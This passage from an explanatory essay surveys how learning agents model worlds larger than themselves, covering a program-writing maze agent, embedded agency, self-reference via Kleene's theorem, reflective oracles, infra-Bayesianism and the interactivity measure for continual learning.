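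The network had little need to learn about forces, though. If one planet orbits one star, its path is an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler found decades before Newton's theory. A network that fits an ellipse to the past positions can predict the next one without representing any force. Representing the force matters when something changes the system. Suppose the star's mass suddenly doubled while a planet was on a circular orbit. Newton's law implies that the planet would move onto an ellipse whose closest point to the star is a third of the original distance, which can't be predicted from the old orbit's shape alone.

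In 2026, Ziming Liu and colleagues replied that the result depends on how the network is built. When they trained a transformer on slightly noisy data to predict continuous positions, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force. A short history isn't enough to fit a whole ellipse well, so the network had to learn something closer to a local law.

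We can't tell from accurate predictions alone whether a network has found the underlying law. The belief states in small transformers show that networks can learn real structure from prediction alone, but in those experiments tracking the hidden state was the best way to predict. A written program may also be wrong, but we can read its rules and change one of them.

### Were these worlds larger than the agent's memory?

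Most of these tests used small worlds. An ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, and a record of an entire game fits easily on an ordinary computer. Pong has two bats and a ball. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World only had to reach the first key.

The environment closest to a larger world is MazeBench, a three-dimensional maze with 256 connected rooms and 100 gems. Zeng and colleagues ran their agent there for 36 hours with GPT-6 Astra. The agent took 27,819 actions, visited 139 rooms and collected 33 gems, slightly more of each than the median of the 50 best human players. After about 20,700 actions it had 30 gems, while an ordinary coding agent with the same language model had 23.

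The record of so many actions was too long for the language model to read at once, so the system had to condense the model's working text repeatedly, but the agent's program remained available throughout. After about 20,000 actions, the program had 2,012 lines of code, while a version of the agent that kept its knowledge in prose had 6,133 lines of notes.

One rule in the program covers ice, on which the player slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. The agent learned this rule after about 2,600 actions. About 25,000 actions later, after the system had condensed the working text at least 20 times, the agent came to a new ice maze in another room. It reused the rule to find a 38-move route to a gem, and every move went as predicted.

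This shows that a program can preserve a rule after the experience it was learned from has dropped out of the language model's working text. But the system still kept the full record on disk and checked new versions of the program against it, which an agent in a world larger than its total storage couldn't do. The count of 2,012 lines also excludes the language model that wrote them. Reusing the rule for ice took no extra space, but the agent first had to add the new room's layout to its program.

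## What if the agent is part of the world it models?

The agents that played ARC-AGI-3 and explored MazeBench ran on computers outside their games, so their models never had to include the agents themselves. An agent in the real world is part of what it has to model. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described this problem in *Embedded World-Models*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2018. To model its world in every detail, an agent would have to model itself in every detail, and that model would be as big as the whole agent. A robot with a million bits of memory would need all of it to record those million bits, leaving no room for anything else.

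This argument applies to a complete record of the agent's state. The agent's program may be far shorter than its memory, and the agent can easily store a description of it. But the agent can't, in general, predict what that program will do.

### A program can contain its own text

It may seem that a program containing its own text would need a copy of that copy, and so on forever. But this Python program prints exactly its own two lines:

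```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked %r. The second line prints the template and fills the gap with a quoted copy of the same template. (The doubled percent sign prints as a single one.) The program avoids an endless series of copies by using the stored text twice, as the thing to print and as the quotation to insert.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that something similar works for any task. If *g* is a computable function of a program and an input, there is a program *e* such that

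$$e(x) = g(e, x)$$

for every input *x*. So a program can do anything with its own text that it could do with another program's text, such as measure it, search it for errors or run it. The simplest construction roughly doubles the program's length. An agent with a million bits of memory and a 10,000-bit program can afford that.

The agent doesn't need a copy of its present memory either, because it can read the original. It needs extra space only to work out what it would do in some other situation, since it must then change a simulated memory while keeping the real one. If the two differ in 1,000 bits, it can store those bits and read the rest from its real memory.

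A model of the whole world must also indicate which part of it is the agent. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent might use a "bridging hypothesis" to connect what it knows about itself from the inside with its theory of the universe. This needn't take much memory, because picking out one of 10⁸⁰ places takes about 266 bits, but finding the right place may be much harder.

### Predicting and then doing the opposite

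Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to draw a map of a road before the builders finish it. The builders will see the map and route the road differently. Any map she draws will be wrong, however much she knows about the builders.

A program can be both the modeler and the thing it models. Suppose a predictor could take the text of any program and always correctly predict whether the program will print 0 or 1. We could then write a program that obtains its own text by Kleene's method, runs the predictor on it, and prints the number that was not predicted. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor exists.

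Most agents have no reason to defy their own predictions, though. A commuter who predicts that she will take the bus and then takes it is right, but she would also have been right if she had predicted the train and taken that.

The same reasoning limits how early an agent can know what it will do. If an agent could always use some method to learn by step 900 what it would output at step 1,000, we could add a rule that made it output something else, and the method would fail. Simulating itself step by step doesn't help the agent predict its output early, because each simulated step takes at least one real step. An agent can still make rough predictions about itself, just as a person can be fairly sure that she will eat breakfast tomorrow without simulating her brain.

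### When every hypothesis is false

Bayesian learning usually assumes realizability, which means that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and starts with a positive probability. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a small agent might technically satisfy this assumption by knowing the true physics and the initial state of the universe, yet be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. To apply Bayes' rule, however, the agent has to know what probability each hypothesis gives to its observations. If the true theory takes too long to run, the agent can't raise the theory's probability when it predicts well. The agent is then uncertain about the consequences of what it already believes, which Demski and Garrabrant call logical uncertainty.

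If the agent limits itself to hypotheses it can run, they may all be false. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the agent gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. The lead will keep switching between heads and tails forever, so the agent will repeatedly go from near-certainty in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

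The agent's predictions are more reliable than its beliefs. Its total loss is never more than one bit worse than that of the better hypothesis so far. This kind of guarantee holds even if no hypothesis is true. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that, without realizability, the agent may badly misjudge averages and hidden variables and fail to identify what causes what.

### Agents that model each other

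Realizability is harder to achieve when the world contains other agents that are modelling this one. Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if those beliefs give nonzero probability to what the other agents will actually do.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best reply to such beliefs is another strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. If we add the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies the players consider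 possible. This is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything it has hypotheses about, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

Leike and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program *T* output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The program *T* may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly *p*, in which case it may answer at random.

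A program can query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite. Let *q* be the probability that the oracle returns yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* is above one half, the oracle must always return yes, but then the program never outputs 1. If it is below one half, the oracle must always return no, but then the program always outputs 1. The only consistent value is *q* = 1/2, where the oracle returns yes or no with equal probability and the program outputs 1 half the time, without contradiction.

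If an agent's hypotheses are programs that can consult the oracle, its best policy is also such a program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that every Bayesian agent of this kind has a grain of truth, even if its world contains other equally powerful agents.

An agent whose beliefs contain a grain of truth may still never try the action that would correct a false belief. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, they approach a situation in which no agent could gain more than a small amount if it alone changed strategy.

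In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues say that the 2016 paper didn't fully prove a solution to the original problem, which concerned Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game, and they supply that proof. They also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future actions, which answers a question other researchers had raised about agents that predict themselves instead of planning.

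No computer can be a reflective oracle. A program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's answers, but it can never determine how close they are. The search that Leike and colleagues describe is also far too slow to be practical. At stage *k* it checks possible answers to the first *k* questions, with probabilities in steps of 2⁻ᵏ. By stage 10 there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. Reflective oracles show that agents can model each other without contradiction, but a bounded agent doesn't have the computing resources to use one.

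### Describing only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel from 2020, starts from the idea that a hypothesis needn't describe the whole world. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis *H* is a set of probability distributions, which may include every distribution that has some property. In the simplest version, the agent picks the action with the best worst case:

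$$\max_a \; \min_{P \in H} \; E_P[\,U \mid a\,]$$

Suppose an agent sees a stream of 0s and 1s in which every second symbol repeats the one before it. The other symbols come from a source too complicated for the agent to model. The agent can bet £1 on any symbol and receives £3 if it is right. On the repeated symbols, it is sure to make £2. On the others, it might lose £1 every time if it always bet on 1. But if it tosses a coin to choose its bet, it makes 50p on average whatever the source does, as long as the source can't predict the toss.

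The hypothesis is true if the world's real distribution is anywhere in the set. A short program can therefore specify a true law about a world far too big for the agent to model in full, and leave everything the law doesn't cover unspecified. PoE-World's small programs also cover only part of a game, but they assign equal probabilities to everything else, which can be wrong.

This makes the agent cautious. If the complicated source produces a 1 90% of the time, always betting on 1 would earn £1.70 on average, but the agent will keep tossing its coin unless it also has a hypothesis that includes this regularity. If its set is very wide, every action may have the same terrible worst case, leaving the agent no reason to prefer any of them. A partial hypothesis also doesn't make calculation easy, because the agent still has to find the worst case.

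### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued for the big world hypothesis in a 2024 paper. Javed had presented the idea a year earlier, and Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarizes it as the claim that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent can't represent the best way to act. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed say the world is also far more complex than any simulator, and conclude that agents must continuously update their approximations.

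The same world can be big for one agent and small for another, depending on their memory. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2020) compares the number of possible states of the world, *N*, with the number of states the agent's memory can take, *M*. In its model, the true state never changes, and the agent receives an endless series of unreliable clues about it.

Suppose there are two possibilities, equally likely at first, and each clue points to the right one 70% of the time. An agent with unlimited memory would eventually be certain, but one with only two memory states can do no better than remember the last clue, so it is right 70% of the time. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover proved a formula in 1970 that gives a maximum accuracy of about 97% with five memory states and 99.95% with ten.

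Leung proves that with more possibilities per memory state, the best strategy can be to ignore some possibilities completely. This can happen even if all the possibilities are equally likely and equally easy to detect, as long as learning is difficult enough. In one of his examples, a worker sees only her team's results. She might always assume she is good at her job and use her limited memory to judge her colleague. If the colleague does the same, they can disagree forever about who is to blame, even though they see the same results.

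### A patch of cells in an endless grid

Leung fixes the agent's memory in advance, whereas Lewandowski and colleagues derive the memory limit from the agent's place in the world. Their agent is a finite patch of cells that follow the same local rule as all the others. Their worlds, which they call universal-local environments, can also run any computation, so they can contain an agent of any finite size.

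Some of the agent's cells receive input from the surroundings, some produce output, and the rest store its internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent's capacity can't exceed the size of that internal state. If its input never changes, the agent must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, while the infinite grid around it need never repeat. The agent probably also needs many cells to store each unit of its memory and many of the grid's time steps to complete one of its own, so it can't track the world cell by cell.

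The agent must also account for more of its surroundings the further ahead it predicts. Influence in the Game of Life travels one cell per step, so the state of a 100 × 100 patch after 100 steps depends on a 300 × 300 area, nine times the size of the patch. After 1,000 steps, it depends on an area 441 times the size of the patch. To predict its own future exactly, an agent would soon need to know about more cells than it contains.

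### Rewarding an agent for adapting

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a measure of how well an agent adapts, called interactivity. It compares the description length of the agent's future behaviour with and without knowledge of its past behaviour:

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

An agent that always does the same thing scores near zero, because its future is easy to describe even without its past. An agent that acts at random also scores near zero, because its past doesn't help describe its future. To score highly, an agent must behave in complicated ways that follow from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible score rises with the agent's capacity. They call the link between interactivity and adaptation a thesis, because it is partly philosophical.

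The formula can give a high score to an agent that hardly adapts. Suppose an agent stores 1,000 random bits and outputs them over and over. Describing the next 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 bits without the history, but almost none given the previous 1,000. The agent therefore scores about 1,000 bits by repeating a fixed routine.

Since *K* is uncomputable, the experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. Over the next few steps, one copy of the predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning. The score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. If the frozen copy's errors add up to 50 and the learning copy's to 20, the score is 30. The agent that repeats its 1,000 bits would now score close to zero once the predictor had learned the pattern.

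Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent does worse on this measure if it stops learning. But the result partly follows from the definition, because if the predictor never changes, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. The proof doesn't show that an agent with some other goal, such as keeping a building warm, would do worse if it stopped learning. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a high score could also learn other behaviours that score no higher.

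They tested two kinds of neural network in a setting with no outside world. At each step, the network received its last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produced the next one. It planned ten steps ahead and learned to choose actions that would raise its score. Deep linear networks, which only add and multiply by fixed weights between updates, kept their scores up. Their actions formed a slowly changing wave that the predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. In deep networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, scores collapsed and the actions had no predictable pattern.

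Making the linear networks wider raised their scores slightly, and making them deeper, up to four layers, raised them much more. But a stack of linear layers can only compute what a single linear layer could. The extra layers helped the network change faster, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much of a world an agent can store. Lewandowski and colleagues add that their training method becomes unstable in deep networks, which may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of network.

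### Does a world with simple rules still require constant learning?

The universal-local worlds are highly compressible because one small table covers every cell. An agent that has the right table never needs to revise it. If our world is similar, an agent might need to learn its basic rules only once.

Some researchers see signs that large neural networks are converging on a common description of our world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when they learn from different kinds of data. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a recent challenge by Gröger and colleagues, who argue that some of this similarity may come from chance correlations that become more common in larger networks. Even if the networks did converge, their common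 description might still need regular updates.

The case for constant learning is strongest for details and shortcuts. Suppose a world has ten regions, each with 100 kinds of object found nowhere else. The rules never change, but working out an object's behaviour from them takes too long, so the agent has to learn it from experience. The agent has room for 100 kinds and spends a year in each region. If it fills its memory once and never changes it, it will recognize 10% of the objects it meets over the ten years. If it forgets the old region after each move and steadily learns the new one over a month, it will recognize about 96%. An agent with ten times the memory could learn all 1,000 kinds and then stop. An agent fast enough to work out each object's behaviour from the rules on meeting it would not need to keep learning either.

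Other agents make it harder for an agent to stop updating its model. A world that can run any computation can contain agents with larger memories than the modelling agent, and they may change their behaviour in response to it. If they do, a model that was accurate last year may be wrong now, even though the rules of the world are the same.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as learning. A learning algorithm is a fixed program that changes the contents of its memory. In their proof for simple automata, Lewandowski and colleagues treat an agent as having stopped learning only if its internal state never changes again. By that standard, an agent that knows every rule is still learning when it updates its record of where things are.

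An agent in a compressible world can therefore keep its rules fixed while continually replacing other things. The maze agent did this on a small scale when it kept its rule for ice but learned the layout of each new room.
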